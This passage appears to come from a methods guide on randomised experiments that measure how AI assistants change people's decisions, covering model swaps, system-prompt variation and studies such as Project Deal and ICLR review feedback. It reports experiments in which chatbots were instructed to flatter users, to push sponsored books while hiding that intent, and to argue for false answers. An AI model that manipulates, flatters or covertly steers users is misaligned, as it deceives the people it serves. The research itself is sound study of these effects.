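Comparing officers who followed the advice with those who ignored it would not measure the effect of use, because careful officers might follow more alerts and also have healthier patients for other reasons. The experimenter can instead divide the effect of the offer by the share of people who took it up. Suppose offering the model to the invented foundation's officers raises the funding rate by 4.8 points, and 60% of them use it. The effect among those users is 4.8 / 0.6 = 8 points. This assumes that the offer changes nothing for officers who don't use the model,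 and that nobody in the control arm has access to it.

The first assumption would be doubtful in Kenya. The assistant read every note automatically, so there was no clear line between using it and not using it. An officer who expected it to check her work might have written more carefully even if she never opened a suggestion, and a green signal might have reassured her.

The second assumption did not hold completely. A configuration error gave some control officers access to AI Consult, causing 45 recorded violations, about 1% of the control arm. That is too few to hide a substantial effect. Conversations between officers in the same clinic could have narrowed the gap between the arms more, but nobody measured them.

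Agweyu and colleagues call their main analysis intention to treat, although they left out 254 visits in which the patient's assigned arm or exposure to the assistant was in doubt. A strict intention-to-treat analysis would have kept them. The numbers left out were similar in the two arms (130 and 124), so the omission probably did not change the result much. A "per-protocol" analysis, limited to visits that followed the trial's rules, gave the same odds ratio as the main analysis, 0.77. It did not measure the effect of using the assistant, because an officer who ignored every alert was still following the rules.

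### Feedback for reviewers at a conference

An experiment on scientific reviewing shows that the effect of offering an assistant can look different from the effect of using it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference where reviewers score each submitted paper and write comments for its authors. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 could post private feedback on it. The system pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It did not see the scores, and reviewers could ignore its feedback.

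The researchers randomised papers and reviews, not reviewers. They divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, a random half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback arm and 22,364 in the control arm. In the feedback arm, 18,946 reviews received feedback. The system found nothing to improve in another 2,692, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed automatic quality checks.

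Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of the controls. This comparison leaves out the reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, which were often the better ones. Of all the selected reviews, at least 22.4% received feedback and were then revised. Selection therefore raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points, less than the 17 points in the first comparison.

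The gap is wider for review length. Selected reviews grew by an average of 21 words and control reviews by 7, so selection added 14 words. Reviews revised after feedback grew by 80 words. Zou and Thakkar's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the organisers' summary of the experiment, lists the 80 words among the main findings and notes that reviewers who ignored the feedback can dilute the measured effects. But the 80 words are not the undiluted effect of the feedback, because reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise, and they may have been more diligent people who would have added more anyway. Dividing the 14 words by the 84% of selected reviews that received feedback gives about 17 words per review that received it. This is a safer estimate of the effect of receiving feedback, because reviewers who received none had nothing to react to.

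The revised reviews seem to have been better. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these pairs from reviewers who adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure applies to the most receptive reviewers. The feedback also affected the papers' authors, who never saw it. They wrote replies that were 6% (48 words) longer when they answered a review selected for feedback.

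Reviewers who received feedback were slightly more likely to edit at least one score before the authors replied (8.1% against 7.5%), but the average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, also not a significant difference. With a third of the papers as controls, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.8 points either way, so the data are consistent with anything from a very small fall in acceptances to a rise of about 3 points. Many papers in the feedback group had feedback on only half of their reviews, which would make any effect on acceptance harder to detect.

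Contamination could also have hidden some of the effect. A reviewer with several papers might receive feedback on one review and apply the lesson to another review in the control arm. The researchers could not check for this because they did not store reviewers' identities.

### When the assignment changes the decisions

Contamination can occur without contact between decision-makers. Raji and Liu argue that the way an experimenter assigns the assistant can change how people respond to it. In the Dane County bail trial, one judge saw the risk score for even-numbered cases and not for odd-numbered ones. Because judges like to be consistent, a judge who sees the score in only half her cases might disregard it even when it is available. Or she might work out what kinds of case receive a high score and apply that pattern to the cases without scores. Either response would make the score look less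 influential than it would be if she saw it every time.

Raji and Liu's mathematical model covers only the first response, and leaves decisions on unassisted cases as they would have been anyway. It supposes that when the advice conflicts with the judge's own view, she follows it with a probability of b + a × s, where s is the share of her cases that have come with advice so far. Take two identical judges. In one scheme, each sees the score in half of her cases. In the other, one judge sees it in all her cases and her colleague in none. Both schemes provide the score in the same number of cases, but the measured effects differ:

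- Each judge assisted half the time: (b + a/2) × d
- One judge always assisted, the other never: (b + a) × d

Here d is the average difference between the recommended decisions and the judges' own. Suppose b is 0.2, a is 0.4 and following every recommendation would raise the rate of cash bail by 10 points. The measured effect is then 4 points if both judges see half the scores and 6 points if one judge sees them all. A court planning to provide the score in every case would want the 6-point estimate.

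Showing a judge the score in half her cases can also overstate the effect of showing it in all of them. She may have time to act on only so many high-risk warnings, and may start to ignore them as they accumulate. She may also lose trust in the score as she sees it make mistakes. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from the theory alone in which direction to correct an estimate.

Raji and Liu simulated several judges using data from the bail trial to see how much this might matter. Changing the assignment scheme altered the estimated effect by a factor of up to ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulations show how sensitive the estimate is if judges behave as assumed, but they are not evidence that real judges behave that way.

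The bail researchers had tested for spillover between cases and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu object that the test could not detect the kind of spillover they describe, in which the judge's behaviour changes with the share of cases that come with a score. The test reshuffled which cases had a score but kept that share the same.

A more direct test varies the share of files on which each officer has the model. The invented foundation could give five officers no model, ten officers the model for a random half of their files, and five officers the model for every file. If officers with the model for half their files fund more of their unassisted files than officers who never have it, the assistance is spilling over to those files. If they respond differently to the model than officers who always have it, the amount of exposure matters. The ICLR experiment also compared none,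 half and all, but it varied the share of assisted reviews for each paper rather than for each reviewer, so it could not test whether a reviewer's own exposure mattered.

Such a test needs many decision-makers. With 20 officers and a ρ of 0.05, the foundation's estimate of the spillover would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, while the spillover in the earlier example was only 3 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take more than 400 officers.

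## Swapping the model on the same task, and what else changes with it

An experimenter who swaps the model wants to change nothing else, but the new model may also answer faster, write longer summaries or refuse some files, and any of these can alter a decision.

### The procedure

The experimenter first freezes the tasks and inputs, so that both models receive the same material. The invented foundation would save the 1,000 applications and the system prompt on one day and let nobody edit them afterwards. If an experiment draws its material at random, the draws have to match across models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which used only simulated participants, matched the draws with seeds, numbers that fix a computer's random choices. The simulated participant with seed 7 faced the same stimuli whichever model played the part, so differences between models could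 not come from the stimuli. In a conversation, an experimenter can freeze only the material and the opening message, because the user's later messages respond to the model's replies.

The next step is to pin the model's version and settings. A supplier can change the model behind a product name, so the name alone does not identify what people used. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), an experiment in which people chatted with three models, lists each model's exact identifier and the dates of use, five days in October 2026. Only the GPT-5.5 identifier contains a version date, so the dates of use matter more for the other two models. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) fixed the seed and set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. The researchers also logged the "system fingerprint"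 that OpenAI's service returns with each answer, to track version changes. Even with these settings, an experimenter needs reruns (repetitions with nothing changed) to measure how much the answers still vary.

Some experiments deliberately let the available models change during the trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), one group of laboratory novices had access to all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial began in June 2025, and the researchers added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, as the companies released them. This suits a study of how access to current models affects novices, but it would not work for a model swap, because a participant's result in late August could reflect the new models, the old ones or several weeks of practice.

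A computer then randomly assigns a model to each file or each officer. The screen shows only "the assistant", so that officers don't know which model they are using. The people who later judge the decisions should not know either. Both models have to run during the same weeks. If the foundation used model A in spring and model B in autumn, a change in the budget or in the quality of applications would look like an effect of the model.

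The software records everything the officers see, including each summary, rating, error message and delay. It may shorten or reformat the model's output before displaying it, so saving only the original output is not enough. The foundation should also ask whether officers used other AI tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that participants in a group without AI may use commercial AI tools "after hours". In a swap, an officer assigned to model A could consult model B on her phone, which would make the two arms more alike.

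Finally, the experimenter compares results for the same item or the same person, as far as the design allows. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 693 people judged whether texts came from a human or an AI. Each had help from a language model under only one of four conditions, so the researchers could not compare the same person across conditions. Instead, they fitted a statistical model to all 7,455 decisions, adjusting for the difficulty of each text and the skill of each participant. Because the assignment was random, this adjustment mainly reduces the effect of chance on the results.

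### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) followed most of this procedure with agents, which are models that act on a person's behalf. In December 2025, the company ran a marketplace for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers went into a system prompt for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised goods, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone, so the employees could not adapt to a different model the way officers in a grant office might.

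Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel, with the same people, belongings and instructions. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In Runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only Run A was real, meaning that people later handed over the goods. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants answered a survey about all four runs before learning which one was real or how the runs differed.

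Opus did better than Haiku on most objective measures. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, by seller's model (44 items) | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
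| Price when selling, allowing for the buyer's model | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying, allowing for the seller's model | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The estimate of 2.07 deals uses person fixed effects, which give each participant a separate baseline. This accounts for everything that stayed the same about them across the runs, such as how many things they offered and how desirable those were. Suppose one seller offers 30 popular items and closes 12 deals with Opus and 10 with Haiku, while another offers three odd items and closes 3 deals with Opus and 1 with Haiku. The estimate uses only the two extra deals each seller closes with Opus, not the nine-deal gap between the sellers. Because a coin toss assigned the model in each run, about half of the participants will have had the same model in both mixed runs, and they provide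 no such comparison.

Item fixed effects do the same for goods, so the analysis compares a bicycle's price only with other prices for the same bicycle. One broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did, with the same seller and buyer. Anthropic calculated the $3.64 estimate by pairing the prices of 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, once through each model. The joint estimate uses all 782 deals from the four runs and, unlike the paired comparison, adjusts for the buyer's model. Runs A and D contain no Haiku agents, so they cannot show a difference between the models, but their additional prices for the same items make each item's baseline more precise. The seller's advantage of $2.68 is about 13% of the average price of $20.05.

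Only completed deals have prices, and random assignment did not determine which deals the agents completed. Anthropic notes that the joint estimate may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. An Opus agent might sell a bike for more because it bargains harder, or because it finds a buyer who wants the bike more. Only the first is a difference in bargaining, although the owner benefits from both.

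A larger problem is interference, because each deal involves two agents. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. These averages cover different goods, so the buyer's model may not explain the whole gap, but the joint estimate is in the same direction. A seller's income therefore depends on which models other people are randomly assigned, as well as on her own. Interference also affects the number of deals. If an Opus agent buys a snowboard that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought, the gap between their deal counts grows by two, although the total number of deals is unchanged.

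The experiment measures the advantage of having Opus in a market where about half of the others have Haiku, not the effect of everyone switching to Opus. The two price effects add up to only 23 cents ($2.68 − $2.45), which suggests that a general upgrade would barely change prices and that most of what one side gains comes from the other. Testing this directly would require randomising whole markets, and Anthropic had only four.

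The participants were also volunteers from the company that makes both models. Every deal was between colleagues, and some participants asked their agents to be nice for that reason. The gap might be larger or smaller in bargaining between strangers or firms.

### Whether people noticed the weaker model

After the experiment, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

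The fairness ratings support this, although they do not test it directly. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bike may consider the deal fair to both sides, not knowing that another agent would have got $65. The survey also asked people to rank the four runs by what they had bought and sold. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run. Chance could easily explain that split (p = 0.345), but so could a real preference for Opus. A preference for Opus would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had ranked their Opus run higher. If 61% of all such users preferred Opus, as in this sample, an experiment of this size would detect the preference only about one time in six.

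Anthropic also found that bargaining instructions made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was $0.95 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one haggled as a cowboy down on his luck because its owner asked it to.

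But participants chose their own instructions, which stayed the same in all four runs. People who ask for hard bargaining may differ from the rest in what they own and how much they want to sell it, and comparing each person's results across runs can't remove those differences. Anthropic's statement that "model quality mattered much more" therefore compares the effect of the model, which was randomised, with the effect of the instructions, which were not. For a fair comparison, the company would have had to assign the instructions at random too.

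### A series of models instead of a pair

Opus and Haiku differ in size, speed, style and other ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. It also cannot show whether an even better model would increase the effect. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, instead tested a series of increasingly advanced models. He randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or with none. They did realistic tasks of about 26 minutes, such as choosing a steel supplier or checking a colleague's analysis of sales data. They earned $15 per task, plus another $15 if an expert rated the result at least 5 out of 7. People took about 8% less time per task for each year of model progress, measured by release date (p ≈ 0.04).

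Each model had only about 25 graded submissions, too few to compare any two models usefully. A line fitted through all 13 models uses every submission, and one unusually slow or long-winded model has little influence on it. A series of models can also show whether the effect keeps growing with better models or levels off, while a comparison of two can show only that they differ.

If each model in a series has peculiarities, the strength of the evidence about progress in general depends on the number of models as well as the number of people, just as adding patients helps less than adding clinicians. Newer models may also differ from older ones in ways unrelated to the quality of their advice. If they all write longer answers, for instance, the trend line mixes the effect of length with the effect of quality.

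A more specific problem with the 8% figure is that it mixes the benefit of having a model at all with the benefit of having a newer one. Merali dated each model in months since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and entered people without a model at month zero. If a task took 25 minutes without a model and 22 minutes with any model, old or new, a line through those points would slope downward even though newer models saved no more time than older ones. About a third of the submissions came from people without a model, so they could affect the slope considerably.

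Among people who had a model, those whose model had ten times the training compute (the computation used to train it) took about 6% less time. This difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.31), and the published standard error is compatible with anything from 16% less time to 6% more. A registration that Merali filed in May 2025 names the effect of training compute on productivity, not that of release date, as the main analysis. It seems to describe this experiment, although its registration number differs from the one in the paper and it planned for 16 models and five professions. So the experiment is weaker evidence that better models save time than its headline figure suggests.

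The results for quality are firmer and more surprising. On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had experts grade what the models produced on their own. Those grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6 out of 7. People working with a model scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, compared with 3.5 for people without one. The slope for assisted work was close to zero, with a margin of error (roughly −0.3 to +0.3 points per tenfold increase) that excludes the half-point slope of the models alone. Replacing an early model with a recent one would therefore have barely changed the quality of people's work, while taking the model away would have lowered it by about 0.8 points.

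These grades also show how the month-zero choice can affect the measured trend. When Merali included the people without a model and plotted grades by release date, quality on the same tasks appeared to rise by almost 0.4 points a year. Among only the people who had a model, quality did not rise with compute.

Merali suggests that users lower the quality of strong models' output towards their own level. The averages are consistent with this, but the experiment did not test why it happens. People may have edited good drafts badly, or given the model too little of the task to work with.

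The flat result does not hold for every kind of work. In an earlier experiment under the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or without help. A tenfold increase in compute cut the time per task by 12.3% and raised grades by 0.25 points out of 7. Every translator first completed a task unaided, which measured their skill without any model's influence. The same increase in compute saved 21.1% of the time for translators who had been slower than the median on that first task and 4.9% for the faster ones, so a model swap tested only on the more skilled translators could have missed most of the effect.

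### What changes along with the model

A foundation choosing between suppliers usually wants to know the whole effect of a swap. If officers read model B's summaries more carefully because the summaries are short, that is part of the effect of choosing B. A researcher who wants to know whether B's assessments of applicants sway officers has to hold summary length constant. The checks below are for the researcher's question, but they also help a foundation understand an unexpected result.

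Swapping the model can change how quickly a summary arrives. If it takes 30 seconds, an officer may start reading the application and form her own view first, whereas if it arrives at once, she sees the rating before she has a view. The order can matter, as it did in the shopping experiment by Wang, Goyal and colleagues. The foundation can remove this difference by generating all the summaries in advance. In a live conversation, the software can delay the faster model's replies to match the slower one's usual response time.

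**Length and tone.** A busy officer may read a long summary instead of the application, and a confident summary may persuade her whatever rating it gives. The foundation can give both models the same word limit and template, then check a sample of the summaries to confirm that they are similar. Correcting for length afterwards is riskier, because each model determines the length of its own summaries. If model A writes short summaries only for simple applications and model B writes them for all applications, comparing the two models' short summaries would compare simple applications with a mix of simple and complex ones.

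Suppose model B refuses to summarise 100 of the 1,000 invented applications, perhaps because they concern illegal drugs. Officers fund those at their unaided rate of 40% and the other 900 at 50%. The overall rate is 49%, only 1 point above the 48% for model A, which understates B's effect when it answers. Because the files are frozen, the foundation can run both models on all of them beforehand and list those that neither refuses. It can then report the effect on that list as well as on all 1,000 files. It should not drop the refused files from model B's arm alone, because the two arms would then contain different kinds of application.

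**Recognisable style.** Officers who use chatbots at home may recognise a model by its favourite phrases or its fondness for bullet points, and trust it more, or less, because of who made it. Using the same template for every summary hides some of these stylistic clues. Having a third model rewrite every summary would also hide some, but could change the content. To test the blinding, the foundation can ask each officer which model she thinks she had. If 20 officers guess between two models, about 10 will be right by luck, and 15 or more correct guesses would suggest that the blinding had failed. Some officers may guess from the quality of the advice instead of its style, so it helps to ask for their reasons and to ask before they see any results.

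**A harness built for one model.** The harness is the software around a model, including its instructions, its tools and the way it handles the conversation. If the foundation has spent a year refining its harness for model A, model B may do badly only because the instructions do not suit it. The check is to build a second harness for B with similar effort and run both models in both. Suppose officers' decisions match an expert panel's in these shares of invented cases:

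| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harness built for A | 70% | 62% |
| Harness built for B | 64% | 71% |

Swapping the models only in the first harness would make A look 8 points better, but B is 1 point ahead when each model runs in its own harness. A plain harness can also hide differences. Merali gave people a standard text chat with limited access to tools, and warns that this may understate what current models can do, especially on tasks that require several steps in other software.

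**Silent updates.** Even a pinned version may behave differently if the supplier changes the software that serves it. To detect this, the foundation can set aside 20 applications that no officer will see and send them to both models every morning. Ratings vary somewhat by chance, so it should first measure how much they vary on ordinary days. If one model's ratings then shift well beyond that range, the foundation can separately analyse the decisions made before and after the shift.

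**Habits from the old model.** Suppose model A rarely gives a rating below 3, so officers have learned to treat a 3 as a warning. Model B uses the whole scale and gives a 3 to sound applications. For the first few weeks, officers may reject sound applications because they still read B's ratings by A's standards. Practice on files outside the experiment helps, and both of Merali's experiments included practice with the assigned model. The foundation could also recruit some officers who have used neither model, or compare decisions from the first weeks with those from the last. Users may also change their requests to suit a new model, and separating the effect of those changes from the effect of the model takes a different experimental design.

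Counting the share of applications funded doesn't require a grader, but judging the quality of an officer's written reasons does. Human graders may prefer fluent prose, and a model used as a grader may favour text that resembles its own. The foundation should remove signs of the model's style where it can, and have graders assess the decision separately from the writing. It can also test whether style affects the grades by giving graders the same reasons in the style of model A and in the style of model B, then comparing the results.

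Using several models as graders helps only if their biases differ. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* had three models annotate its outputs separately, which can reveal disagreements between them. But all three came from OpenAI, so any bias they shared could have gone unnoticed. A foundation comparing models from two suppliers would do better to use graders from a third, and to check a sample of their grades against grades from experienced officers.

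## Keeping the model and changing its instructions

An experimenter can also keep the same model in every arm and change only its system prompt. Because the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are the same, every arm has the same knowledge and nearly the same ability. The arms differ in the aims the deployer gives the model. In the invented grant office, one version of model A might have instructions to favour young organisations and another to mark them down. If officers fund different applications with the two versions, the foundation can't attribute the difference to one model being more capable.

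Changing only the instructions keeps ability nearly constant, but not entirely, because a model may carry out one instruction better than its opposite. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models discuss reasoning questions with people and told the models which answer to argue for. The models conceded in 8.0% of conversations where their assigned answer was false, but in only 1 of 1,467 where it was true. Defending a false answer is harder, and this can account for some of the difference in results between two prompts.

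This design cannot measure how strong a model's tendency is without instructions. If officers fund more young organisations under the favourable prompt, that shows that a deployer can use model A to influence their decisions. But model A may not favour young organisations without that prompt. If it does, the tendency is also present under a neutral prompt, so measuring it requires an arm with no model or a different model.

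Researchers can at least check how far their instructed model departs from ordinary ones. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models and found that their instructed version was much more sycophantic than those models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by contrast, found that leading commercial models endorsed users' actions about as often as the version instructed to do so. The 2025 paper's results are therefore a better guide to ordinary use, at least on that measure.

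### Four prompts instead of two

The simplest experiment compares two opposite instructions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* tested this with 800 people and GPT-4o, telling the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The difference in results is large and easy to detect, but the comparison can't show which instruction caused it. For that reason, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and adds a challenging assistant in two of its studies.

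A neutral prompt is not quite enough either, because any change of wording can alter a model's output. The foundation also needs a placebo prompt, which asks for the same thing as the neutral prompt in different words. Suppose it randomly assigns four prompts to applications from young organisations:

| Prompt for model A (invented example) | Young applicants funded | Difference from neutral |
|---|---|---|
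| Favour young organisations | 46% | +6 points |
| Neutral | 40% | – |
| Neutral, reworded | 41% | +1 point |
| Mark young organisations down | 37% | −3 points |

The favourable instruction moved officers by 6 points and the unfavourable one by 3. If the foundation had tested only these two opposed prompts, it would have found a gap of 9 points and might have assumed that the two effects were equal. The unfavourable summaries may have had less effect because officers were already wary of young organisations. If the foundation currently uses the favourable prompt and is thinking of dropping it, the relevant figure is the 6-point effect of that prompt rather than the 9-point gap.

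Establishing such an asymmetry takes a lot of data. The neutral rate counts twice in the calculation, (46 − 40) − (40 − 37) = 3 points, so chance variation in that arm does too. Even if every decision were independent, measuring this difference to within 3 points either way would take about 6,000 young applicants in each of the three arms. Making the neutral arm twice as large as each of the opposed arms would reduce the total somewhat. The invented foundation, with 1,000 applications of all kinds, could treat the asymmetry only as a hint.

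The placebo row shows the effect of wording alone, which can be large. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested whether models met an exact count required by their instructions. One wording with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with a positive wording, while another with "avoid" barely changed it. Among positive wordings, a longer one lowered compliance by 6.7 points and one that put the target later lowered it by 18.2. A placebo should therefore match the other prompts in length and layout. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), three wordings of the same information changed the scores of simulated participants by 1.3 to 13.3 points, depending on the model and the simulated study.

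A single placebo also tests only one of many possible wordings. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) used eight placebos and 24 paraphrases to test sixteen models that shop on a user's behalf. The placebos changed only irrelevant details, such as the order of clauses, and the real instructions changed what the models bought 3.8 times as much. No people made decisions in any of these three tests, so they don't show how much a rewording would change an officer's decisions. The foundation could write ten neutral prompts, run model A on all 1,000 files with each, and give officers the two prompts whose ratings differ most. If officers fund similar shares under both, wording alone probably doesn't explain a large effect.

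Even with a reworded neutral prompt, officers might be reacting to seeing age in the summary at all, because both opposed prompts mention the age of the organisation and the neutral ones do not. A further prompt could test this by telling the model to state each applicant's age without letting it affect the rating.

### Checking what users saw

If officers make similar decisions under all the prompts, they may have resisted the model's slant, or the instruction may not have changed the model's output. To find out which, the experimenter has to compare what the model showed them under each prompt. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that could bear on their participants' decisions and had a language model mark which ones the chatbot raised in each conversation. They then checked a sample of these ratings against ratings by human assistants. Of the arguments the chatbot raised, 62.0%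 supported the user's initial leaning under the ordinary prompt and 77.3% under the more sycophantic one.

Because users' own messages shape a full conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann also rated the chatbot's first replies to standard opening messages. In those replies, the ordinary version was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. For the sycophantic version, the difference was 66 points.

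The check has to cover everything the model does, including its questions. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated a shop in which one model wrote a question for the customer and another, which was not told which product had a sponsor, recommended a product. Instructing the first model to ask about the sponsored product's advantage and leave out its rival's raised the share of sponsored selections by 30 percentage points. Someone who read only the recommender's instructions would have found no bias in them.

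Dropping the conversations in which a model disobeyed its instructions would introduce a new bias. In the study by Jones and colleagues, models instructed to argue for a false answer conceded in 11.0% of conversations where the user had disagreed from the start and 2.6% where the user had agreed. Excluding the conversations with concessions would remove some of the most resistant users from that arm and make the instruction look more persuasive than it was. It is safer for the main analysis to keep everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, as it is when some people don't use the assistant they were given.

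Another check is to vary the strength of the instruction. The foundation could tell model A to mention youth as a point in an applicant's favour, to give young organisations the benefit of the doubt, or to add a point to their ratings. If their funding rises with each step, the effect is less likely to be an accident of wording. Testing only one strength can mislead. In Li's shop, a softer commercial instruction changed no selections. Shimizu and colleagues used five instructions, from buying only when certain to "just buy the best match". Under the most cautious, all sixteen models almost always declined to buy when product information was missing or contradictory. Under the most permissive, some still declined nearly every time and others almost never did, so a test with only the cautious instruction would have made the models look alike.

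### Instructions to sell

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that a chatbot's instructions greatly changed people's real choices. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot whose instructions varied. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the others on average.

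| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide the intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

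The detection score is the average share of the books each participant named as promoted that actually were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The conversational format added little, since the neutral chatbot's 4.4-point lead over the search engine was not significant. Telling the chatbot to persuade added 34.4 points. Each chatbot ran on one of five models from different companies, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models within any condition. An experiment that only swapped models might have suggested that the assistant hardly affected which books people chose.

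The figures for labelling and concealment need more caution. The researchers ran the first three conditions in January 2026 and the last two in February, so a comparison across the two months could also reflect differences in who signed up. This does not affect the 14.8-point difference between the labelled and concealed versions, which ran in the same month. The researchers did not instruct any chatbot to steer people away from sponsored books, so the experiment cannot show whether that would work equally well.

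The transcripts suggest how the steering worked. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average when the chatbot had plain instructions to persuade. The tactic most strongly correlated with customers choosing a sponsored book was raising doubts about the *other* books. The model chose its tactics in response to each customer, so this tactic may not have caused the choices. The correlation is still a good reason for the invented foundation to record how officers treat older organisations too, because an instruction to favour young organisations might work by making summaries of the others less favourable.

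### Instructions to agree

Conlon and Schwardmann could interpret their experiment's result only because some decisions were made without a chatbot. They gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot or talk to a more sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot's system prompt differed only in encouraging it to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Half of the conversations used GPT-5.2 and half GPT-4o.

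The outcome was the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices vary). The gap was 1.03 among people who decided alone. The ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, even though it mostly supported what people already thought. The gap was 0.03 narrower with the sycophantic chatbot than without a chatbot, which is indistinguishable from no change.

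Neither chatbot left people further apart than they would have been deciding alone. The sycophantic prompt did leave them 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary prompt, so a study comparing only the two prompts would have been right about the effect of the instruction but might have concluded that sycophantic chatbots polarise people. Conlon and Schwardmann think that even a flattering chatbot supplies considerations people had missed, and the ordinary version did reduce errors on tasks with correct answers. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people further apart.

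*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, varied both slant and sycophancy. Participants read AI search results for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates, and the results had either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. Combining the two factors produced four groups and let the researchers use all of the participants to estimate each effect. Slanted information had a strong effect on attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. All four groups read slanted information, so, as with the 9-point gap in the grant office, the design can't show whether the favourable results raised support or the unfavourable ones lowered it.

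### Instructions to be wrong

Jones and colleagues used instructions to control how accurate an adviser was. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the correct answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, every adviser followed the same instruction to argue against the participant's answer, right or wrong, so that conversation measures the effect of the adviser's earlier record.

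In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those with a helpful adviser adopted its answer, compared with 80% for the mixed adviser and 61% for the unhelpful one. In a second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. These students did notice some of the difference between advisers. When they disagreed with the adviser in the first four conversations, the helpful one persuaded them 83% of the time and the unhelpful one 53%, and they later rated the unhelpful one as wrong more often. But in the fifth conversation they were about as likely to adopt the unhelpful adviser's answer as the helpful one's. A third experiment, which also randomised whether people received feedback, confirmed that the adviser's record mattered only when they did.

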